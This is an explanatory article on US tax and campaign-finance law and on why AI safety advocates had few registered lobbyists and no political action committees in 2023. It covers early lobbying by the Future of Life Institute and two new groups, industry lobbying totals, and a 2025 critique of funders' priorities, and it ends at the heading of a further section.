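# The lack of lobbying and campaign organisations among AI safety advocates in 2023

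## How US law treats charities, lobbying groups and campaign money

In 2023 the risks of advanced AI drew more public and political attention than in any earlier year. Yet AI safety advocates, meaning the people and groups pressing for policy against severe or catastrophic harm from the technology, had almost no registered lobbyists in Washington, no political action committee and few ties to election campaigns. The reasons were partly money and judgement, and partly law. In the United States, an organisation's legal form determines how much it may lobby, whether it may take sides in an election, and how much a gift to it costs the donor after tax.

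The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) oversees charities, private foundations and advocacy nonprofits, which are tax-exempt under section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code. Political action committees (PACs) and super PACs, whose purpose is to spend money on elections, report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| Legal form | Gifts deductible? | Donors public? | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
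| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | No | Within limits | No taking sides |
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) with one or a few donors | Yes | Yes | In effect none | No taking sides |
| Advocacy nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | No | No | Unlimited | Some, but not as its main activity |
| PAC | No | Yes | Not its purpose | Limited gifts to candidates |
| Super PAC | No | Yes | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, no gifts to candidates |

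### Charities

Most American think tanks and research groups are charities, a status open to bodies with religious, scientific, educational or similar purposes. Anyone may give a charity any amount and deduct the gift from taxable income. In return, charities face two restrictions on political activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for Congress by one of its legislative attorneys, traces them to 1934, when Congress ruled that lobbying could be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, and to 1954, when Senator Lyndon Johnson added a ban on taking part in election campaigns. There is little record of debate on either restriction, but the worry in 1934 was apparently that deductible gifts would fund lobbying.

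The ban on campaigning by charities applies to any amount of it. A charity may not endorse or oppose a candidate, hand out campaign literature or give a campaign anything of value, and it can lose its tax exemption for a single breach. The IRS can also tax the money spent on the banned activity at 10%, and at a further 100% if the charity fails to recover it in time.

At election time, a charity may still do strictly neutral work, such as candidate debates, voter registration drives and voter guides. Single-issue groups have to be careful even with these. Chung notes that the IRS may see bias in a guide that covers only the issues important to the organisation, or that compares candidates' positions with its own. A charity that graded candidates on AI policy alone, shortly before a vote, would be taking a legal risk. Its staff may campaign as private citizens, as long as the charity doesn't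 support their campaigning.

Charities have to give the IRS the names of their large donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year. The public version of their filing leaves the names out.

### What counts as lobbying

Tax law uses the word "lobbying" more narrowly than everyday speech does. It means trying to influence legislation, and the IRS counts as legislation the acts, bills and resolutions of any legislature from Congress down to a local council, along with ballot measures and votes to confirm appointees. Decisions by the executive branch, agencies and courts fall outside it. A charity could therefore spend a whole year urging the White House to write an executive order on AI, or telling an agency how to word a regulation, and for tax purposes it would have done no lobbying at all. (The duty to register as a lobbyist comes from a separate statute with its own definitions,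 so "no lobbying" on a tax return and "no registered lobbyists" are different facts.)

The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, published in the eCFR, sets out the exact tests. A message to a legislator or legislative staff is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public is grass-roots lobbying only if it meets both conditions and also encourages people to act. Telling readers to contact their senator counts as encouragement, as does printing the senator's phone number, supplying a petition, or naming the committee members who are still undecided.

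A communication that lacks any one of those elements is ordinarily not lobbying. Giving a legislator a paper on a state's environmental problems is not lobbying if the paper takes no position on any bill or specific proposal. Likewise, a briefing for congressional staff on what AI systems can do and how they might fail would not be lobbying. Even a newsletter article that praises a pending bill and recommends its passage is not lobbying of the public if it does not ask readers to do anything. A stricter rule applies to some paid mass advertising on highly publicised bills just before a vote.

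"Nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" does not count as lobbying, even if it reaches a firm conclusion or supports a particular bill, provided that it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds. The regulation gives the example of a study that finds a pesticide extremely harmful, supports a Senate bill to ban it and names the undecided senators on the committee. The study qualifies for the exception, but would lose it if it also told readers to write to those senators.

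An organisation that submits testimony against a bill on its own initiative is lobbying, but giving technical advice in response to a committee's written request does not count as lobbying. A letter from one senator's aide is not such a request.

The regulation also stops organisations from relabelling lobbying material as research. In another of its examples, an organisation spends $5,000 on a balanced report mainly for use in a lobbying campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The report counts as lobbying, and the organisation must report as lobbying spending what it paid for the research in the six months before the mailing. If it had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, on the scale normal for such work, only the cost of the mailing would have counted.

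### How much a charity may lobby

A charity can accept the default rule, which limits lobbying to "no substantial part" of its activities but does not define the phrase. The IRS and the courts look at all the circumstances, including how much time lobbying takes and how central it is to the organisation's purpose. There is no fixed percentage. Chung cites cases in which courts accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending, but notes that the share of spending does not necessarily settle the question. The rule also has a looser definition of lobbying, and courts have counted articles that urged the public to react to general policy positions without mentioning a bill.

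The alternative is the spending test, which Congress created in 1976. A charity can opt in by filing Form 5768 at any time in the tax year. The test replaces the vague standard with a sliding scale, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives as follows.

| Slice of the charity's annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Total allowance at the top of the slice |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
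| Next $500,000 | 15% | $175,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $225,000 |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | $1 million (the cap) |

A charity that spends $5 million a year may put up to $400,000 of it, or 8%, into lobbying. The first three slices of the scale allow $225,000, and 5% of the remaining $3.5 million adds $175,000. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, which sets the scale, limits appeals to the public to a quarter of the allowance. This charity could therefore spend all $400,000 on meetings with lawmakers, but at most $100,000 of it on public appeals.

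To find where the cap binds, set the allowance equal to $1 million:

$225,000 + 5% × (spending − $1.5 million) = $1 million

The lobbying allowance stops growing once a charity's spending reaches $17 million, so the test restricts large organisations far more than small ones. A charity that spends $500,000 can use a fifth of it for lobbying, one that spends $17 million about 6%, and one that spends $100 million only 1%.

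A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. It loses its exemption only if its lobbying spending normally exceeds 150% of the limit, which the IRS generally judges over four years. If the $5 million charity spent $500,000 on lobbying in one year, it would owe $25,000. If it averaged more than $600,000 a year, it could lose its charity status. An organisation that loses that status through too much lobbying cannot then become an advocacy nonprofit.

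Because the percentage a charity may spend on lobbying is highest on the first part of its budget, several small charities can lobby more than one large one. Ten independent groups with budgets of $1.7 million could each spend $235,000 on lobbying, or $2.35 million in total, while a single group with the same combined budget could spend $1 million. To prevent a charity from splitting up to raise its limit, the statute treats charities as one organisation if one must follow another's decisions on legislation, or if people from one can control such decisions on the other's board.

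Few charities take up the option, oddly enough. Chung quotes a 2012 estimate that under 2% of eligible charities had done so.

### Private foundations

A private foundation is also legally a charity, but its money comes from one source or a few, often a single family. Congress regulates it more strictly to prevent abuse. It must publish the names of its large donors. It cannot use the spending test, and it generally owes a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying. A foundation that spent $1 million on lobbying would owe $200,000, and another $1 million if it failed to correct the spending in time. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe up to $10,000, and up to $20,000 more if they refuse to correct it. Hardly any foundation would pay that, so the tax effectively bans foundations from lobbying.

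The ban does not stop a foundation from supporting a charity that lobbies. In a letter about common misconceptions, the IRS (2004) explained that the question is whether the grant is earmarked for lobbying, which it defined as an oral or written agreement that the grant will pay for lobbying. A general support grant, which the charity may use as it sees fit, involves no such agreement. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells its funder it lobbies a state legislature on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax on the grant, even if the charity later spends that money on lobbying.

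The charity's own lobbying ceiling still applies. If a foundation gives $2 million in general support to the $5 million charity above, the charity may still spend only $400,000 on lobbying from all its income combined. The foundation can neither require the charity to lobby nor choose the bill.

A foundation may give a grant for a particular project that includes lobbying, up to the amount budgeted for everything else, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying and has no reason to doubt the budget. If a project costs $500,000, of which $100,000 is for lobbying, the foundation may give up to $400,000. It need not ask where the other $100,000 will come from. If the charity then lobbies more than it planned, the foundation owes no tax for that year, although it now has reason to doubt the charity's next budget.

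Grants to an advocacy nonprofit are harder to make. The foundation has to supervise how the recipient uses the money, ban lobbying in the grant agreement and make all reasonable efforts to enforce that ban. It can fund the group's research, for example, but not its lobbyists.

A foundation may also work on policy directly. It can publish studies, discuss broad social problems and press executive officials about regulations without incurring tax, as long as it does not give lawmakers its view on specific legislation or call on the public to act on that legislation.

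### Advocacy nonprofits

A 501(c)(4) group, officially a "social welfare organization", can lobby without limit. Lobbying can even be its only activity, if the lobbying serves the group's social purpose. The same is true of trade associations and labour unions, which come under neighbouring paragraphs of the tax code.

An advocacy nonprofit may also take sides in elections, as long as this is not its primary activity. There is no numerical threshold for "primary", so the IRS weighs money, staff time and other resources case by case. It proposed clearer rules in 2013 and received a record number of public comments, but it did not finish the rules, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. A group that spends its own funds on elections owes a tax of 21% on the smaller of that spending and its net investment income, so a group with no investment income owes nothing.

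Donors to an advocacy nonprofit get no tax deduction, but they can stay anonymous. Since 2020 these nonprofits have not had to name their large donors even on the forms they file with the IRS, although they must keep the names on record in case the agency asks. Donors can also stay anonymous when the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, because the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, the AI news publication Transformer criticised the use of this arrangement by one of the networks that safety advocates later built.

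Many causes have both a charity for research and education and a sister advocacy nonprofit for lobbying. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). A group that planned to lobby heavily had argued that denying it charity status violated its freedom of speech. The Court disagreed, saying Congress had only declined to subsidise the group's speech, not prevented it. It noted that the group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) and collect tax-deductible gifts for its other work through a separate charity.

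### PACs and super PACs

A traditional PAC collects money from many people and passes it to candidates. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual may give a PAC $5,000 a year. An established PAC that supports several candidates may give each of them $5,000 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately. PACs that are newer or support fewer candidates may give $3,500, the same limit as for an individual giving directly. In 2023 that limit was $3,300, according to JD Supra's *FEC Releases Increased Contribution Limits for the 2025-2026 Election Cycle*.

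Under these limits, a PAC works well for a few dozen well-off donors but poorly for a single very rich one. Giving fifty candidates the full $5,000 for the primary and again for the general election costs $500,000. A hundred people could supply that by giving the maximum in one year, or fifty people could do so over two years.

Super PACs have no such limits. They emerged in 2010 after two court rulings. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections. A federal appeals court then applied the same reasoning to donations in a case involving SpeechNow, a group that wanted to pool individuals' money for advertisements for and against candidates. According to the FEC's summary, the court held that limits on donations to such a group violated the First Amendment.

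A super PAC may accept any amount of money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the exceptions, mainly foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks. A super PAC may not contribute to candidates or parties or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors.

Charities and private foundations cannot fund political campaigns, and a charity may not set up a separate political fund to get around the ban. Campaign money must come from individuals, companies, unions or advocacy nonprofits.

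### What a gift costs the donor

The top federal income tax rate in 2023 was 37%. For a donor in that bracket who itemises deductions, a $1,000 deduction saves $370 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a $1,000 gift to a charity costs $630 after tax. Gifts to advocacy nonprofits are generally not deductible (IRS, *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*), so a gift to one costs the donor the full amount. The same is true of gifts to PACs and super PACs.

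For $63 out of pocket, a donor can give $100 to a charity or $63 to an advocacy nonprofit. Each dollar that reaches the advocacy group therefore costs the donor about 59% more. On a $10 million gift the difference is $3.7 million, which is significant even to a billionaire, but the law does not prohibit the gift.

The gap has narrowed a little since then. From 2026, a new limit reduces top-bracket deductions by 2/37ths, so a $100 deduction saves the donor $35 and the charitable gift costs $65. Donors also get no deduction for the first 0.5% of their income that they give away. For a donor with an income of $1 million, that is the first $5,000 of gifts, according to Mondaq's *OBBBA provisions impact charitable contribution deductions*.

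How far any of this explains the 2023 gap is disputed. The calculations above assume that the donor can still choose between the two kinds of gift, which is no longer true of money already in a private foundation. The foundation can support research, education and charities that do some lobbying of their own, but the donor has to use money from outside it to hire lobbyists directly or back a candidate, and gets no tax deduction for doing so.

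## What safety advocates had in Washington in 2023

By the end of 2023, three organisations concerned about catastrophic AI risk had registered lobbyists in Washington: the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Only the Future of Life Institute had any at the start of the year. Safety advocates had no PAC or super PAC. In the 2022 elections, people from the same circles had run a political operation backed by tens of millions of dollars. It worked mainly on pandemics and collapsed along with its donor in November 2022.

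### Sam Bankman-Fried's political operation

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. From 2021 he funded Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit run by his brother Gabe that lobbied Congress for spending on pandemic prevention. In early 2022 a super PAC, Protect Our Future, joined it. Bankman-Fried gave the super PAC about $27 million, nearly everything it raised, and it spent most of the money in Democratic primaries for the House.

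Protect Our Future spent more on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon's new sixth district, than on any other candidate. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a Georgetown University think tank on emerging technology, but he ran on preventing pandemics. The group spent more than $10 million on him, an enormous sum for a House primary, and his rivals criticised the spending. On 17 May 2022 he lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by roughly two to one.

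The lobbyists were working on biosecurity, so AI safety advocates hardly lost a lobby when FTX fell. They did lose a donor who cared about their subject, along with staff and contacts who might have turned to it. Bankman-Fried's charitable fund had paid for AI safety research, and FTX had put about $500 million into the AI company Anthropic. In May 2022 he had also talked of spending from $100 million to $1 billion on the 2024 elections, although he took the remark back that October. It is unclear whether any of that money would have gone to AI.

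FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterm elections, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The FTX scandal continued throughout the following year, while AI was becoming a political subject. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked politicians to return Bankman-Fried's donations. Prosecutors alleged that he had put more than $100 million of customers' money into politics, some of it under other people's names. His trial opened on 3 October 2023, and the jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

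The damage that the collapse of FTX did to AI safety advocates is hard to measure. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the public barely connected FTX with AI risk, but that journalists and officials who dealt with the subject did. The participant said the collapse "seriously undermined the insider credibility" of the community's most powerful institutions, but left them enough credibility to work with. Another participant doubted that people answering polls on AI knew or cared whom Bankman-Fried had funded. These are impressions from inside the community, and they are compatible. But lobbying and campaign finance depend on the insiders who did make the connection. A candidate who had just returned one effective altruist's donation had an obvious reason to hesitate before accepting another's.

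### The year's events and the first registrations

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings on AI, known as the Insight Forums, between September and December.

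| Date in 2023 | Public event | Safety groups' lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| January | | The Future of Life Institute already has outside lobbyists |
| 22 March | Pause letter | |
| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a Senate subcommittee | |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | |
| 14 July | | First registration for the Center for AI Policy takes effect |
| 1 August | | Second registration for the Center for AI Policy takes effect |
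| 11 September | | Registration of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund takes effect |
| 13 September | First Senate forum | |
| 30 October | Executive order on AI | |
| 20 November | | The Center for AI Policy's registration as an organisation takes effect |
| 6 December | Last Senate forums, one of them on "doomsday scenarios" | |

The dates in the right-hand column are easy to misread because federal law gives a new lobbyist 45 days to file, so a registration can take effect well before it is published. Press accounts relied on the published filings and dated the first lobbyists of both new groups to late 2023, but the effective dates fall in the summer and early autumn.

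Whichever dates are used, nobody from the two new groups was registered to lobby during the spring. The first registration for the Center for AI Policy took effect nearly four months after the pause letter. The registration for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm took effect fifteen weeks after the center's extinction statement and two days before the first Senate forum.

### Three small lobbying efforts

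The Center for AI Policy was an advocacy nonprofit founded in 2023 to press Congress for binding safety law, and for most of its first year it had five or fewer full-time staff. Its first two lobbying registrations were in the names of Jason Green-Lowe, later its executive director, and Jakub Kraus. Kraus's registration, as reproduced in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, gave this purpose: "Support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." The only bill it listed, however, was the AI Labeling Act of 2023, Senator Brian Schatz's proposal to require labels on AI-generated content, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. There was little other legislation in Congress for a lobbyist with this purpose to support. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a one-page framework for AI regulation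 in September but no bill, and the Center for AI Policy did not publish its own model legislation until the following April.

Safety advocates may also have hired outside lobbyists. The news organisation ProPublica keeps a searchable copy of the federal disclosures, which also has an entry for a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy" with four outside lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen. Judging by the name, this seems to be the same group, but nothing in the entry confirms it. The engagement ended after a couple of quarterly reports.

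The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy nonprofit attached to the Center for AI Safety. According to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, it was formed in July 2023, had two employees that year, took in $718,870 and spent $139,139. Press accounts reported that each of the two new groups spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter. TIME's article on AI lobbying, which used data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, reported a lower figure of $80,000 for the Action Fund for the whole year.

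Even the lower figure is 57% of the Action Fund's total spending in 2023. A charity with the same budget, using the spending test, could have spent only about $28,000 on lobbying. The separate legal form therefore let the Action Fund spend much more on lobbying than a charity could, even at this small scale. The Action Fund also finished the year with most of its income unspent, as one would expect of an organisation less than six months old.

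The Future of Life Institute, a charity, is an exception to the claim that safety advocates had no lobbyists, because it had been paying them for years. The bills listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* run from the federal spending act for 2021 to a spending bill from the summer of 2023. They include the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act and several yearly bills that fund, among other things, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards for AI. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a conservative-run website, describes the aims of the lobbying as more federal money for AI safety research and a stronger version of NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk. The lobbying concerned budgets and voluntary standards, and none of the listed bills would have restricted an AI developer.

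One of the three lobbyists on those filings was Tony Samp, who had been the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes him as head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper and lists OpenAI among the firm's clients. The institute's experienced help therefore came from a firm that also worked for a company the institute wanted Congress to regulate, an overlap that is common in Washington.

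A second team of four, from the law firm Dentons, registered to lobby for the institute on "Advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues". The sequence of its reports suggests it started around the middle of 2023. *Future of Life Institute* on congress.wiki puts the Dentons filings at about $450,000 up to March 2026, which would average about $40,000 a quarter.

The institute could have afforded much more. InfluenceWatch gives its assets as $2.4 million in 2020 and $537 million in 2021, after a very large gift. It spent about $16 million in 2021, and a charity with a budget of that size can spend roughly $950,000 a year on lobbying if it has opted in to the spending test. By late 2023 the institute was probably the only safety organisation that had the money for a sizeable lobbying team and could legally fund one, but it hired outside firms on modest retainers. The readership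 it could call on was also not large by the standards of American pressure groups. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) counts just over 40,000 newsletter subscribers.

No other group devoted to catastrophic AI risk is known to have had registered lobbyists in 2023, though some may have talked to Congress without registering any. The law generally treats someone as a client's lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. According to ProPublica, an organisation with its own lobbyists also need not disclose lobbying that costs less than $13,000 in a quarter, and neither must a hired lobbyist who is paid less than $3,000. Safety funders were also paying for fellowships and think-tank work that put people close to policymakers, none of which counted as lobbying.

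### The industry's lobbying in the same year

Counts of the organisations lobbying on AI differ, but all show a sudden jump. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported a rise from 158 organisations in 2022 to 451 in 2023. A later OpenSecrets count, cited in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, was 460 for 2023. The consumer group Public Citizen found 566, up from 272, because it also included related subjects such as self-driving vehicles and facial recognition.

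Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* is the most detailed of these studies. It counted 3,410 pairings of a client with a lobbyist in 2023, more than double the year before. Many lobbyists had several clients, so the number of people was 2,136. Corporations and business groups accounted for 85% of the pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 81 lobbyists working on AI, Microsoft had 60 and Amazon 35. The safety groups' filings list about a dozen people, most of them outside lobbyists with other clients.

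Public Citizen also counted the lobbyists who reported lobbying the White House on AI-related issues. There were 323 in the first quarter of 2023 and 931 in the fourth, when the executive order came out.

These figures overstate the organised opposition to AI safety law. Only about a fifth of the lobbyists worked for technology companies. The rest worked for banks, hospitals, carmakers, universities and others who mostly wanted to know what AI rules would mean for them. Axios (2023) found AI in the lobbying disclosures of Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues. The $957 million that OpenSecrets attributes to organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 is also a poor measure of AI lobbying, because it covers everything those organisations lobbied on, including taxes and trade. The law does not require them to break the sum down by subject.

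Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that the official figures probably understate what technology companies spend on influence, because they leave out conversations that do not concern specific laws.

Spending by individual companies gives a better sense of proportion.

| Organisation | Lobbying spending, all subjects | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1 million | July–September 2023 |
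| Amazon | $4.3 million | July–September 2023 |
| Google | $3 million | July–September 2023 |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | July–September 2023 |
| OpenAI | $380,000 | All of 2023 |
| Scale AI | $200,000 | July–September 2023 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $120,000 | July–September 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $80,000 | All of 2023 |
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 | July–September 2023 |

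The quarterly figures come from Axios, and the OpenAI figure comes from the Center for AI Policy, which was lobbying on the other side of many of these questions. Meta spent about $55,000 a day on lobbying, so the Action Fund spent about as much in the whole year as Meta did in a day and a half.

The companies in the lower half of the table were newer to lobbying. Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen was among the loudest opponents of AI regulation, both registered to lobby for the first time in 2023. OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist that year, having previously relied largely on visits and testimony by its chief executive. The new safety groups arrived in Washington at about the same time as the specialist AI companies and spent less, but not vastly less. However, the companies had allies with established Washington offices,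 including Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor, and the Chamber of Commerce, which was already well known in Congress.

Industry lobbyists spent much of this period teaching. In a 2024 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, lobbyists described spending their time on slides and briefing papers that explained the technology, while urging Congress not to copy the European Union's AI law. Varun Krovi, who by then ran government relations for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the agency that this approach worked because the lobbyist was not asking for a vote on any bill. Charities could give the same kind of briefing, but they had far fewer people to do it. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the experience to explaining something to a person "in the front row of a heavy metal concert".

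### What insiders said about being unprepared

The LessWrong discussion began by asking why the community had not planned, years in advance, for a time when people outside it would start to listen. Several replies agreed that it had not. One organiser of volunteer projects said the movement had "relatively few do-ers compared to thinkers", and that the thinkers had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. Another participant could not recall any discussion of the possibility that opinion might shift so suddenly.

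A researcher at an AI company said he had expected the subject to become mainstream eventually, and had assumed that the community's demands would grow step by step as more people came round. He would have wanted more "huge asks" ready beforehand if he had foreseen how fast the change would come. The lobbying record fits his account fairly well, since the new groups had registered months before any of them had a bill to propose.

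Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote in a comment that by 2022 he expected a flood of interest, partly because language models were getting good enough to frighten Google and partly because well-connected people at a party had begun to sound anxious. He cut back his technical research and spent the year on papers and introductory material for the public. This preparation helped his organisation produce the extinction statement, but it had no lobbying arm until July 2023. He added that the Center was short of money and was trying to raise enough to hire a writer.

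Other participants thought the question unfair. One pointed out that the field had been tiny until the year before, and that for most of the previous fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care, with no sign that this would change. The same participant added that it was unclear what policies to prepare, since any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. Another rejected the premise, saying that within months of the FTX disaster, AI risk had become a respectable concern, newspapers were sympathetic, and the British government was putting millions into safety research. Nearly everyone in the exchange, on both sides, judged the year by how well the community had communicated, and lobbyists and campaign money hardly came up.

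## The view that funders made an avoidable mistake

By 2025, some people blamed donors for the lack of lobbyists. Jason Green-Lowe, who by then ran the Center for AI Policy, made this case at greatest length in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts that he began as the Center was running out of cash. He argues that funders of AI safety work kept paying for research when they needed political pressure, and that they could have seen this at the time. In the spring of 2023, warnings from figures such as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman alarmed Congress. Safety advocates had no concrete policy to offer and no network to promote one, he writes, "so the opportunity was wasted". He acknowledges that the series was partly a fundraising appeal, so he had a direct interest in its conclusion.

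### Why more research would not be enough

Green-Lowe separates governance from technical research on making AI systems safe. Developers want systems that do what they are told, so a good technical method needs little promotion, but companies have reasons to resist rules. A company that releases a risky model early keeps the profit and the market share, while the harm from an accident would fall on everyone. Companies already know this, so another paper explaining it would not change their behaviour. Their incentives have to change, and he thinks only Congress can change them lastingly, because a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Biden's, and Congress can override state laws.

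He argues that the value of governance work is roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the people promoting them. If that power is close to zero, improving the ideas achieves almost nothing.

Even a sympathetic Congress would have little time for each AI proposal. Green-Lowe imagines a hard-working aide who splits 3,000 hours a year across six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology has twenty subtopics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are twenty-five AI proposals, each gets one hour. After interruptions it is more like 20 or 30 minutes. He made up these numbers for illustration, but his meetings gave him some evidence of how little congressional offices knew. In December 2024, at least five offices, some of whose members sat on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April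 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

Green-Lowe's argument about staffing follows from this. Research helps advocates more when there are many of them to use it. On a building site with a thousand workers, one full-time surveyor makes everyone more productive, but if there are only two people, both should be putting up walls. Green-Lowe then ranks governance work by its distance from the incentives of AI companies, which he wants to change.

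| Steps away | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | A law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Advocacy | Giving a legislator questions to ask at a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting and political research | A model bill, a poll, a survey of state laws |
| 3 | Commentary on policy ideas | A paper on where to set a computing threshold |
| 4 | Theory and forecasting | An overview of catastrophic risks |

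He would assign perhaps 10% to 20% of the field to drafting and most of the rest to advocacy. In his judgement, most existing research is three or four steps away. One of his posts lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted as bills.

The Nucleic Acid Screening Act, introduced in 2024, is a better example because it was an actual bill. It would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist could not order a pathogen designed with AI. According to Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. This supports his charge of neglect, but it is weaker support for a charge against funders. Groups that already had money and staff could have endorsed the bill, since an endorsement takes a few hours and a charity may give one within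 its lobbying allowance.

The building-site comparison also fits Green-Lowe's own organisation badly. At full strength the Center had ten employees, only two of whom were lobbyists. He wrote that he could not cut the others because lobbyists need a policy expert, a technical expert, two kinds of organiser, a communications director and someone to coordinate them. Congressional offices had asked whom the Center represented and whether it had talked to the groups its bill would affect, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. His argument is persuasive, but it means that a small team of lobbyists can need a larger staff to support it, including some people who do research.

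### Counting researchers and advocates

The best-known evidence for the view is Green-Lowe's estimate that US AI governance has more than three researchers for every advocate. He made it in 2025 by spending a few hours going through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or public engagement as advocates. He split managers' time between the two groups and divided support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. This gave the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one.

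The count covers only people who seemed to favour some active governance of AI. It leaves out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone working mainly on recruitment, fundraising or conferences. It also leaves out the Center's ten staff, whom he expected to need other jobs soon, and the 22 at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He excluded most people based abroad, although he thought much British research was just as relevant to American policy.

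Those choices move the ratio a good deal, and his own figures are enough to show by how much.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With the Center's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With an allowance for researchers who also advocate | 182.5 | 65.75 | 2.8 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
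| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

The third row uses Green-Lowe's own allowance, which supposes that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals. Researchers are still well ahead in every version. The two groups would be level only if he had misclassified about 73 people, more than a third of the researchers he counted.

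A more serious weakness is that he sorted people by job title. Under his rules, a policy analyst who spends the week drafting a model bill counts as a researcher, even though drafting is work he wants more of. So readers can't tell from the count how many of the 202.5 were writing the distant, theoretical papers that he criticises. They also can't easily check the count, because he kept the list of names semi-private. He did this because some groups prefer a low profile, and offered to show the list to people with a good reason to ask.

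*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, repeats the same ratio as "~3.6 researchers per advocate". Its author heads CeSIA, a French think tank that itself meets policymakers about AI risk. A footnote traces the ratio to Green-Lowe's count of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates. Because the essay reuses that count from a year earlier, it doesn't show whether the balance had since changed.

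Even if the count is right, it doesn't follow that donors misallocated their money, because nobody has shown what the ratio of advocates to researchers ought to be. Green-Lowe says advocates should outnumber researchers. The CeSIA essay suggests equal numbers, or perhaps three advocates for each researcher, and calls this a rough calculation. Neither compares the field with a successful movement, such as the campaigns for clean air or car safety, to see how that movement's staff divided their time.

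A donor also needs to know what one more person in each job would achieve, and cannot work that out from the ratio of researchers to advocates. Three researchers per advocate might be sensible if capable advocates were hard to find, or if the research also served regulators, companies and foreign governments, but it might equally be a disaster. The building-site argument is strongest when there are hardly any builders, so the small number of advocates matters more than the ratio. Fewer than 60 people, many of them not lobbyists, is a tiny group to cover a legislature of 535 members and some 250 committees and subcommittees.

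### Where the money went and who decided

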